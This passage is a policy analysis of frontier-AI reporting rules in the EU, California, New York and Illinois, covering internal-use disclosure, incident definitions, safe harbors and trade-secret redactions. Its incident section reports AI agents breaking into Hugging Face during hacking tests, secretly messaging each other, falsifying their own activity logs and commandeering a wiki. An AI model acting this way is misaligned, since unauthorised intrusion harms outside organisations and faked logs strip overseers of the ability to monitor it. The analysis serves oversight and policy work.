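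A European model report must describe a model's use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what companies should disclose about that use. They propose a list of questions in four categories and consider what a company would risk by answering each one publicly.

| Category | What a developer would disclose | What publication could cost |
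|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores; the share of internal computing that goes to in-house models; sudden gains over public models | Rivals learn about research strategy or a coming model, and may speed up their own work |
| Usage | The tasks models perform; how long they work without human direction; how much of their work people review | Rivals copy working methods; the public learns that people review very little |
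| Safety mitigations | Monitoring systems; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for unintended behavior | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn how to get around the safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how staff can raise concerns | Weak internal processes embarrass the company, or give rivals an excuse to do no better |

Because of these costs, internal use is better suited to confidential reporting than to publication. The details that would help an official judge the danger, such as how a company monitors its models and where the monitoring fails, would often help an attacker too. For most items, Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing a general description and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. They concede that this can't fully protect a company's reputation, since a regulator may also object to what it reads.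 But giving regulators the chance to object seems like a reason to require the reports.

If companies can't answer everything, the paper suggests starting with four questions that it considers valuable and relatively cheap to answer:

- What concerning behavior does the company monitor its models for, and how would it respond?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
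- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question looks the most useful, because a company could answer the other three in general prose that hardly changes between reports. A percentage is harder to keep vague, and officials could see it fall as models take over more of the work. They would still need an answer to the second half of the question, because a change counts as reviewed even if the reviewer approved it in ten seconds.

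Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report every 90 days or whenever their internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first. SB 53's default schedule requires only the quarterly reports. If a company starts using a far more capable model the day after it finishes a quarterly assessment, officials may hear nothing about it for three months. The difficulty with requiring reports after significant changes is that companies would decide for themselves what counts as significant.

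A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Kolt and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may test less rigorously if it has to disclose what it finds. SB 53 has this weakness because it requires only summaries of assessments the company has made. A fixed list of questions would reduce the problem, because a company would have to answer each one whether or not it had done the work. Officials could learn a lot from the answer "we have not tested this".

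### What the receiving office needs

Kolt and colleagues, a group that included Google DeepMind employees, name four qualities that a government recipient should have:

- **Information security:** it can protect sensitive information from theft and misuse.
- **Technical competence:** it can understand the reports and draw conclusions from them.
- **Governance capacity:** it has the resources and legal authority to respond.
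- **Independence:** it has the motivation to respond systematically and impartially.

They describe this combination as a new "muscle" that governments still have to develop.

The security an office needs depends on how much it receives. A two-page summary may contain few secrets, while the EU AI Office holds unredacted reports from several competing companies, which makes it an obvious target for spies. Kolt and colleagues suggest that some information could go to specialist agencies, such as a cybersecurity agency for results about hacking. That would limit the damage from any one breach and get the results to people who understand them, but no single office would then have all the information.

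Technical competence is a more immediate worry in California, because the Office of Emergency Services mainly does work that has little to do with evaluating AI models. The governor's 2026–27 budget gives the office 1,914 positions and $3 billion, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). Of these, 641 positions and $2.4 billion are for managing grants and disaster funding, and another 533 positions are for emergency management services.

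The office needs only a few people to read the summaries. If ten companies each filed four a year, two or three specialists could study all 40 closely. Finding those specialists is hard, because the people who can judge a dangerous-capability test are also the ones developers hire to run it.

The summaries could also go unread because the law doesn't require anyone to read them. An unread report may still do some good, because the company has to collect the facts and stand behind them, but no one will learn of a danger from it. California's legislature could easily fix this by extending to the summaries the duties it already imposed for incident reports. The office would then have to review each summary and include anonymized findings in its annual report.

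Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, respond more broadly to the worry about competence. They assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, but argue that regulators are still better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to set detailed rules. They recommend overseeing developers closely and urgently building up regulatory capacity. Reading reports is one way to build that capacity, because staff who have read several companies' quarterly summaries for two years will know what a thorough one looks like, even if they understood little of the first batch.

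It is harder to keep officials independent, because those who depend on companies for information, technical explanations and perhaps future jobs may come to see the risks as the companies do. Confidentiality makes this capture hard to detect, because outsiders can't compare what officials knew with what they did about it.

The state systems are too new to tell whether companies have captured the agencies that run them, but industry opposition did influence the systems' design. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers replaced public risk assessments with confidential summaries and removed independent audits partly to address opponents' concerns. Lobbying a legislature is different from capturing an agency, but these changes left fewer people able to notice if an agency became too deferential.

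The best protection is probably to have more than one group read the reports. Kolt and colleagues propose giving independent experts access to much of the safety information and having them advise the government. New York officials have the power to share summaries with other government bodies, and using it could serve a similar purpose.

The state laws are weakest on governance capacity. If a summary showed that a company's internal models had learned to evade its monitoring, California's Office of Emergency Services could prepare for an emergency, but SB 53 gives it no authority to make the company do anything. The attorney general could act only if the company had also broken the law, for example by departing from its own framework.

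Supporters can reply that the information is useful even when officials have no power to intervene. Legislators can use it to see where the law is inadequate, and officials can check a confidential summary for contradictions with the company's public framework. These uses wouldn't help much in a crisis that developed over days, and they depend on the summary reaching the right person, so New York's power to share it matters more than it might appear to.

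Giving the recipient more power can discourage disclosure, because a company that expects a regulator to restrict its model has a reason to reveal as little as it can. Reports may also expose the company to lawsuits. Kolt and colleagues suggest "safe harbors" that protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part, combined with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A safe harbor would have to protect only the act of reporting. If it also covered the reported danger, a developer could escape responsibility for a reckless decision by describing it to the government in advance.

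## When something goes wrong: incident reports and the Hugging Face breach

Companies must provide periodic summaries whether or not anything has happened, but they must file an incident report only when an event meets the law's definition of an incident. The law then sets a deadline for telling the authorities. The definition usually matters more than the deadline, because a company doesn't have to report an event the definition doesn't cover.

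The two main uses of incident reports are helping governments respond to threats and helping people learn from failures. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) emphasize government response. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes several reasons to learn from incidents, such as preventing repeats, discovering new risks and finding out whether safeguards work. Emergency responders need fast reports of a few severe events, while people trying to learn from failures need many more reports, including some about near misses, which are failures that could have caused serious harm but did not. The paper counts near misses as incidents, though it notes that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

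### What the laws count as an incident

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gets unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

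Only the deception category can apply before anyone has been harmed. This is partly because lawmakers narrowed some of the categories to events that "actually result in harm" to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

New York's law also became narrower. The version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm", according to the National Law Review, so companies would have had to report some near misses. The March 2026 amendment replaced this approach before it took effect and aligned key definitions with California's.

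The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the Code of Practice, signatories also report serious cybersecurity breaches.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
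|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, with key definitions aligned with California's | Serious incident |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief that one did | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
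| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, same as California | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Later summary | Anonymized annual report to the governor and legislature from 2027 | Similar annual report from 2028 | No routine sharing of lessons across the industry |

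The state deadlines come from Counsel Stack's copy of the incident section of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). The European wording comes from Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The 24-hour rule applies only when a developer discovers that a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, so the event must already meet the definition of such an incident. If a model escaped and threatened lives but had not yet hurt anyone, the rule would probably apply only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way the definition requires. A sensible company would call the police anyway, but the law seems not to require a warning when it would be most useful.

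New York's deadline is shorter than California's and harder to postpone. A California developer can argue that it had not "discovered" an incident while it was still investigating. In New York, the 72 hours start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Both states let companies amend a report later, so a developer doesn't need a full explanation before it files.

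The EU has a separate incident rule, Article 73 of the AI Act, for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medicine. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes the European Commission's consultation on guidance for the rule. Under Article 73, the time limit for reporting starts when a provider learns of a potentially serious incident and finds at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the provider can file an incomplete report first and finish it later.

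### Who learned about the Hugging Face breach, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model. AI agents built on these models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack took place on July 11–13, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. It told law enforcement and published an account on July 16, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It knew then that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but not whose agent. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible and said so publicly on July 21.

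TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia* quotes an EU official saying that OpenAI told the EU about the breach before announcing it publicly. Anthropic also notified the EU before disclosing on July 30 that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. A Commission spokesman confirmed on July 23 that OpenAI had sent a notification, but he would not discuss the details, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI* (2026).

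### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The office later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

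Most of the definition supports Snow:

| Reportable event | How it applies to the breach |
|---|---|
| Access to model weights that causes injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An AI cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is the right kind of conduct, but nobody has reported more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but there was no reported injury |
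| Deception of the developer | Arguable |

Whether the incident fits the deception category is less clear than Snow's answer suggests. According to Mission Local, METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks like a deceptive way to subvert monitoring. OpenAI could reply that this happened during an evaluation, but SB 53 excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability. The exception would not apply if "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, which seems the natural reading, but it might if the phrase covers misbehavior more generally.

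Someone would still have to show that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". A model that will falsify its logs while hacking another company seems to make a catastrophe more likely, but the statute doesn't define how large an increase must be to count as material, or what to compare it with. METR's findings came out about two weeks after the hearing, so Snow's statement doesn't settle how the state would classify the incident in light of them.

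A shorter deadline would have made little difference, because OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21. Counting from July 20, it would have had until August 4 to report under California's rule, or until July 23 under New York's if that law had been in force. But July 20 may not be the right starting date, because OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May. An earlier warning sign might have started New York's reporting period, depending on how much the company knew then.

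State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Each company decides first whether an event fits the definition, so California can't conclude from a lack of incident reports that nothing reportable has happened.

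Other American laws didn't fill the gap. According to a Reuters explainer carried by CNA, public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state has a law on breaches of personal data. A company that finds alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if investors, consumers and personal data are unaffected. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the breach to argue for better information-sharing requirements.

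### Why OpenAI told European officials

The European rules can cover incidents that cause fewer than 50 casualties and less than $1 billion in damage. The AI Act covers serious harm to property, including indirect harm, and an attack on another company's live systems might qualify. Such an attack fits more easily under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, because the Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code gives companies five days to report them, and by the available accounts, OpenAI reported within about a day of identifying its agents.

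The duty was already in force in July, although the Commission could not yet fine companies for breaking it.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One reason for doubt is that the Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. OpenAI described only one of the two models in the July breach as unreleased. A company would have a stronger argument that it didn't have to report an escape if all the models involved were unreleased.

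The other doubt is about how companies can judge uniformly whether an incident is "serious". *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raised this problem for high-risk systems while lawmakers were still finishing the Act, and it also applies to general-purpose models.

OpenAI's other incidents suggest that its threshold for reporting is fairly high. In September, independent researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. The company said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. The Commission told *Euractiv* that OpenAI had not filed an incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026).

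News organizations disagree about whether OpenAI filed an incident report on a third case, in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's took over DseWiki, a German site for software developers, and used it as a message board. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between May 11 and July 2. When journalists asked about the incident, a Commission spokesman said OpenAI had sent an incident report, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Eleven days later, *Euractiv* wrote that OpenAI had not reported the DseWiki case. The spokesman may have meant the Hugging Face report, or one of the news organizations may be wrong, but outsiders can't check because the incident reports are confidential.

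The Commission sought more information after the notification about Hugging Face. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Euronews* report that the AI Office sent formal requests for information after finding the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily provided about their incidents insufficient. The Commission has confirmed that it sent requests to leading developers, without naming them. It asked about external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. California's emergency office has no comparable power to demand answers after an incident report.

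### What the public learned voluntarily

OpenAI told the public that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, though no law required it to, and Hugging Face also chose to publish its account. The notification to Brussels fulfilled a reporting duty, so the public got only confirmation that it existed.

Most of the detail came from an investigation that OpenAI permitted METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to conduct. They published their findings in late August. According to Mission Local's account of METR's report, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed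 the problem.

Because of these limits, the report was much more useful for understanding the agents than for judging the company. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the researchers had done a good job but that their report hardly discussed OpenAI's organizational failures. A regulator would need to know about those failures to decide whether the company could prevent another breach.

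OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders investigate at all. But the next company can refuse, and neither SB 53 nor the European rules would automatically require an outside investigation.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

On September 18, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, responded to the summer's incidents with a policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). The brief points out that the public learned about the incidents from AI companies, breached companies, independent researchers and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. Each of its seven recommendations addresses a problem that came up during the year.

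| GovAI's recommendation | Example of the problem |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | California officials said the Hugging Face breach was below their threshold |
| Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's testing exemption covers an escape |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI decided what outside investigators could examine |
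| Require more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers | Hugging Face could not identify the developer when it disclosed the attack |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Agents had falsified some of their own activity logs |
| Test safe harbors for candid, early reports | California's attorney general announced an investigation after OpenAI disclosed the breach |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | EU rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry |

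Many of the other recommendations depend on the recommendation to trace agents. A company can't report an incident until it knows that its model was involved. If Hugging Face had been able to identify the agents as OpenAI's, it could have contacted the company immediately. Tracing would also make it harder for a developer to keep quiet about an incident, because the victim would know which developer to ask.

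Independent investigation would add the most to current law. California and New York require a short statement, which is enough for a first alert but not for other companies to learn how to avoid the same failure.

### Would officials receive too many reports?

An obvious objection to reporting near misses is their potential number. Developers run huge numbers of agents, and under a loose definition, any attempt by an agent to open a file it shouldn't could count. A small state office could not read all the reports and might miss serious warnings among trivial ones. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape California's management of AI risks for years.

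Even counting incidents is difficult. The activity on DseWiki could be one incident, 3,103 or 14,666, depending on whether officials count the episode, the agents or their edits. Requiring one report per underlying failure would avoid most of this problem. It would also make the reports more useful, since officials need to know why the agents were able to use the site.

The more serious objection is that the standard is vague. A company can easily tell whether someone has died, but it's harder to tell whether an event "could have" caused a catastrophe, because almost anything could with enough bad luck. Cautious companies would report everything and aggressive ones almost nothing, so the number of reports would depend more on how a company's lawyers interpret the rule than on how safe the company is.

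Lawmakers could make the definition of a near miss less vague by basing it on what happened instead of what might have followed. For example, a law could require a report whenever a model gains access, without the owner's permission, to a computer system outside the developer's control. That would cover the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three cases without requiring anyone to estimate a probability. It would probably also cover the RubyGems incident if the researchers are right. The law could also require a report when a model disables or falsifies monitoring that its developer relies on.

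Less serious failures could go into the quarterly summaries that large developers already have to send. Officials would then get urgent notice of the few events that might require action, and could look for patterns in the rest at their own pace. This would be much better than waiting until someone is hurt, though it wouldn't catch every important near miss, and lawmakers would have to update the list as new kinds of failure appeared.

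Some warnings are also more useful to other developers than to the government. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the industry's own safety body, calls for getting timely, actionable information to the right recipients. A developer that discovers a flaw in widely used testing software should tell its competitors that day. This can't replace a report to the government, because competitors have no authority to make each other fix anything.

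### Legal exposure and safe harbors

A company that reports a near miss creates a record that prosecutors, regulators and people suing it may want to use. Suppose reporting would cost the company $5 million in legal fees and lost business. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that outsiders will discover the incident, which would cost it $20 million. The expected cost of silence is $2 million, so a company that cared only about money would say nothing.

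Better tracing of agents could change that calculation by raising the chance of discovery. If that chance rose above 25%, silence would become more expensive than reporting. Legislators could also increase the penalty for concealment. A safe harbor would lower the cost of reporting, which would have to fall below $2 million in this example.

Existing laws contain some weaker protections. California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Under the Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Neither protection necessarily stops an enforcer from using the information in a report.

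The safe harbor that Kolt and colleagues propose would go further. Critics can fairly ask why a company whose model hacked someone should get any protection. One answer is that officials could promise only not to use the report as evidence against the company. They could still investigate the incident and penalize the company for what they find, and people harmed could still sue.

A safe harbor could protect only companies that report before outsiders find the problem, which would give them a strong reason to look for problems early. But in July, OpenAI went public the day after it identified its agents and would still have received no protection under that rule, because Hugging Face had already published its account. Measuring promptness from the company's own discovery would be fairer, but a company might then avoid investigating too closely, so the protection should depend on whether it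 ought to have noticed sooner.

Aviation has a near-miss reporting system with similar protections, but a pilot who admits a mistake is in a different position from a company with billions of dollars at stake. GovAI recommends a trial program, which seems right. Officials could compare the number and quality of reports before and after it began, and end the protections if companies mainly used them to escape responsibility.

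### The House incident-reporting bill

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face breach. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) explains that developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering them. The Commerce Department would decide which models the law covers and would have to tell congressional leaders and the chairs of relevant committees about the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

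The bill could be broader than SB 53 because it might require a company to report a dangerous capability before a model has used it to hurt anyone. How much broader would depend on the reporting thresholds, which Commerce would write in consultation with AI developers and other experts. That consultation could make the thresholds more realistic, but it would also let companies argue for the kind of harm requirement that left the Hugging Face breach outside California's law.

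If Commerce had covered OpenAI's models and treated the breach as a safety incident, the company would have had until July 27 to report it. Congressional leaders might then have received an official account that month. Instead, members of Congress had to ask OpenAI for records, and Mission Local reports that they had little success.

The bill had not become law by mid-September. The Reuters explainer of September 16 said that federal legislation on reporting dangerous AI behavior had been introduced, but that companies had no general obligation to disclose such behavior when they discovered it.

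## Protecting trade secrets and dangerous details

Every disclosure duty eventually covers information that a company has good reason to keep secret. The three state laws list the acceptable reasons for secrecy together in one sentence, but hiding a clever test from competitors and hiding the answers from terrorists are different problems that need different rules.

### Three reasons to withhold information

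One reason to withhold information is to protect trade secrets. A trade secret is information that its owner keeps secret and that has commercial value because it is secret. Model weights and algorithms are obvious examples, but Hattingh (2025) explains in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that virtually any information that meets both conditions can qualify. For AI companies, he lists training data, system prompts, research ideas, business strategy and knowledge of what does not work, among other examples. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability can be a trade secret. Companies in other industries have claimed trade secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and data on workplace diversity.

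A second reason is the security of the developer's own systems. A company that published exactly how it guards its model weights would help people who want to steal them. The third is danger to the public, for example when a test shows that a model can give correct instructions for part of a weapon.

| | Commercial value | Developer's security | Public danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A cheaper way to test a model | A gap in the monitoring of internal models | A model's correct answers about making a weapon |
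| Who would misuse it | Competitors | Thieves and hackers | Anyone planning an attack |
| Who would suffer | Mainly the company | The company, and the public if someone steals a dangerous model | The public |
| How long it stays sensitive | Until rivals catch up | Until the company closes the gap | Possibly for decades |
| Could the public's need to know justify publication? | Sometimes | Rarely, while the gap is open | Almost never |

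A single test can produce information the public should have, trade secrets, and dangerous details. Suppose a company asks a model 200 questions about a dangerous pathogen and it answers 150 correctly. The 75% score is important for the public to know and would give an attacker almost no help. The questions were expensive to write, and rivals would like to have them for free. The model's answers could be dangerous, and if the testers had to get around the model's safeguards, a description of how they did it would help others do the same. If the company cuts the whole passage about the test from its public report, it also withholds the score, which it could have published safely.

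A company's interests are most likely to conflict with the public's when it withholds information for commercial reasons. Both want to keep instructions for making a weapon secret. But a company can also cite security to hide something that is merely embarrassing, so officials need some way to check security claims too.

### What companies may cut from published documents

California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical redaction rules. A frontier developer may redact a published framework or transparency report when "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the full text for five years. New York's rule is in *Transparency requirements* (New York State Legislature,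 2026), the part of the RAISE Act on publication.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has an express right to see the full text | Nobody outside the company | Nobody yet, but the new office may consider making companies send it their frameworks | An independent auditor, from 2028 |
| Who can challenge a redaction | The attorney general, by suing a large developer | Same | Same, and the auditor can report an improper redaction |

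None of these laws sets up a procedure for challenging a redaction. An attorney general would have to argue in court that the redaction was unnecessary and that the company had therefore failed to publish a compliant document. The five-year rule helps because it preserves the evidence, but an attorney general who has seen only the redacted version may have no reason to sue. The laws do not give members of the public a right to sue over a redaction.

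The fines may also be too small to matter. If publishing a testing method would cost a company $10 million in lost advantage, a $1 million fine would not persuade it to publish, even if the fine were certain.

The 2025 version of New York's act would have let the attorney general see a company's unredacted safety protocol on request, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The March 2026 amendment dropped that right. The new office could restore some of this access through rules, since the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) mentions that the rules might require companies to send the office their frameworks. Companies already publish their frameworks, so officials would learn something new only if they asked for the unredacted text.

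The act's public-records exemption covers incident reports and internal-use assessments but doesn't mention frameworks, so keeping an unredacted framework confidential would depend on the general exemptions in New York's records law. These cover, among other things, trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger the security of a company's computer systems. They would probably protect most of what a company redacts, but the office would have to show that an exemption applied to anything it withheld.

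The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to the unredacted versions of everything a large developer publishes under the act, but let the company restrict that access by requiring auditors to read the documents on its premises and forbidding them to take notes or make copies. The audit covers the whole section of the act that contains the redaction rule, so an auditor could report that a redaction was unjustified.

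State officials may not get the auditor's full account, though. The company redacts the audit report before publishing it and sends officials the same redacted copy. If an auditor's criticism of a redaction could reveal the secret, the company could cut the criticism too. The act's public-records exemption covers unredacted audit reports in the state's possession, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some, but the act doesn't say how.

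Companies also hold other people's secrets, because they license data and hire outside testers under non-disclosure agreements. In a commentary for the *American University Business Law Review*, Martinez points out that SB 53 lets a developer redact only its own trade secrets, so it would have to redact a supplier's secrets on the separate ground of complying with another law. The developer might breach a contract by redacting too little, or break SB 53 by redacting too much. Contracts usually allow disclosures required by law, but SB 53 encourages companies to publish more than the minimum, and this exception may not cover what they add voluntarily. Martinez recommends writing an exception for safety disclosures into new contracts. This seems inexpensive, and it would remove an excuse for disclosing as little as possible.

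### Can redactions empty a framework?

Hattingh published his critique of four bills, in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois, on September 15, 2025, two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. He was mainly worried about lawful redactions.

If a developer invents an efficient new safety test that a rival could copy after learning its basic premise, the developer could cut the entire procedure from its framework and still comply. Readers would know that the test existed but couldn't judge whether it was any good. The same could happen with safeguards, so a framework might cover every required topic but tell the public very little.

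Hattingh also expects companies to claim more trade secret protection than they are entitled to. Whether something is a trade secret often isn't settled until a court decides, so a company with an arguable claim has a strong incentive to redact first, particularly if it wants to hide the information for some other reason. He adds that generous exemptions now could make stricter rules harder to impose later, because the Constitution's Takings Clause can protect a company's reasonable expectation of secrecy.

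He proposes two remedies:

- **A public-interest limit.** A company could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. It could still redact the same passage for public safety or national security.
- **A way to contest redactions.** The company would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them. The company would have a chance to respond and to suggest another way of disclosing the information, and would then publish the revised document.

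The second remedy has precedents. Hattingh notes that federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already require companies to justify trade secrecy claims if the government challenges them. Under the chemical rules, members of the public can petition the government to challenge a claim.

None of the enacted laws contains a public-interest limit on redactions, sets a procedure for contesting them, or defines what counts as a sufficient justification. The laws also give officials weaker access than the bills did, since every bill except California's let the attorney general ask for the unredacted document.

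The Illinois audit is the main improvement over California's and New York's laws. Hattingh had called the audits in the Michigan and Illinois bills the most promising safeguard, but he doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to decide difficult trade secrecy claims. SB 315 partly addresses the concern about interest by banning both financial ties between the company and the auditor and payment that depends on the result. But the company still chooses the auditor, and the act calls for experience in model safety, which is of limited use in deciding whether a test method is commercially valuable.

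Hattingh considers the public-interest limit the more important remedy, mostly because of the expectations it would set. Under the current laws, though, a way to contest redactions seems more urgent. The word "necessary" already gives an attorney general a standard for judging redactions, but nobody in government has an express right to see the redacted text.

Neither remedy deals with information that a company never writes down. A company facing stricter redaction rules could describe its tests in more general terms, which, unlike a redaction, would leave no visible gap and require no justification. Hattingh accepts that developers would keep considerable freedom over what to include, and argues that this would keep his first remedy from being too burdensome. It is also a reason to doubt how much the remedy would achieve. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" may help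 a little. A law could do more by listing what every account of a test must include, such as how many questions the testers asked, what result would have triggered safeguards, and whether anyone outside the company checked the work.

Forcing a company to publish a new safety test could also reduce its incentive to invent the next one. That is a real drawback, but safety tests differ from most trade secrets because the public is better off if every developer copies a good one.

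### What keeps a filed document secret

Companies may redact only the documents they publish. Martinez infers that they can't redact what they file with the state, such as summaries of internal-use assessments. But companies write these summaries themselves, so they can still keep sensitive details from officials. Whatever they do include stays secret only if the agency protects it.

California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' whistleblower reports from its public-records law. The state constitution requires the Legislature to justify such limits on access. The Legislature explained that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It didn't mention trade secrets, yet the exemption covers every report in full, including passages that are harmless or have become so over time.

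Like California, Illinois limits internal-use summaries to people who need to know, and officials in both states must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before passing on an incident report. New York's rules are looser. They limit the summaries to authorized staff, and the New York State Legislature's *Reporting* (2026) allows but doesn't require the office to consider those risks before sharing a report.

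When a federal agency receives a document, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) governs its disclosure, not state exemptions. FOIA lets anyone request government records, but Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.

The Supreme Court made Exemption 4 much easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual stores received in food stamp payments, and a grocery trade group fought to keep the figures secret. The Court dropped the lower courts' requirement to prove that releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm. According to *When Algorithms Meet Regulators*, a guide for AI companies from the law firm Baker Botts, information is now confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private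 and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether information could qualify without that assurance.

A frontier developer that restricts access to its test results and files them through a confidential portal should usually qualify for confidentiality, without having to show that a rival could use them. This protects trade secrets well, but it can also keep a safety result secret when its release would embarrass the company but not help a competitor.

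Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold a document but does not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act, however, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information unless the law authorizes them to. Baker Botts warns that new AI transparency rules might supply that authorization. The warning seems overstated for a law that only requires companies to publish a framework, because such a law does not appear to let officials release other documents. Still, Congress has set different rules for different agencies. Accident investigators may publish data containing trade secrets, while the Food and Drug Administration may not reveal how companies make their drugs. A federal law on frontier AI should therefore specify what officials may release.

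Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they receive. It specifically protects trade secrets, source code, and public and national security. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need to assess risks and exercise their powers under the Act, and they must protect that data with adequate cybersecurity measures.

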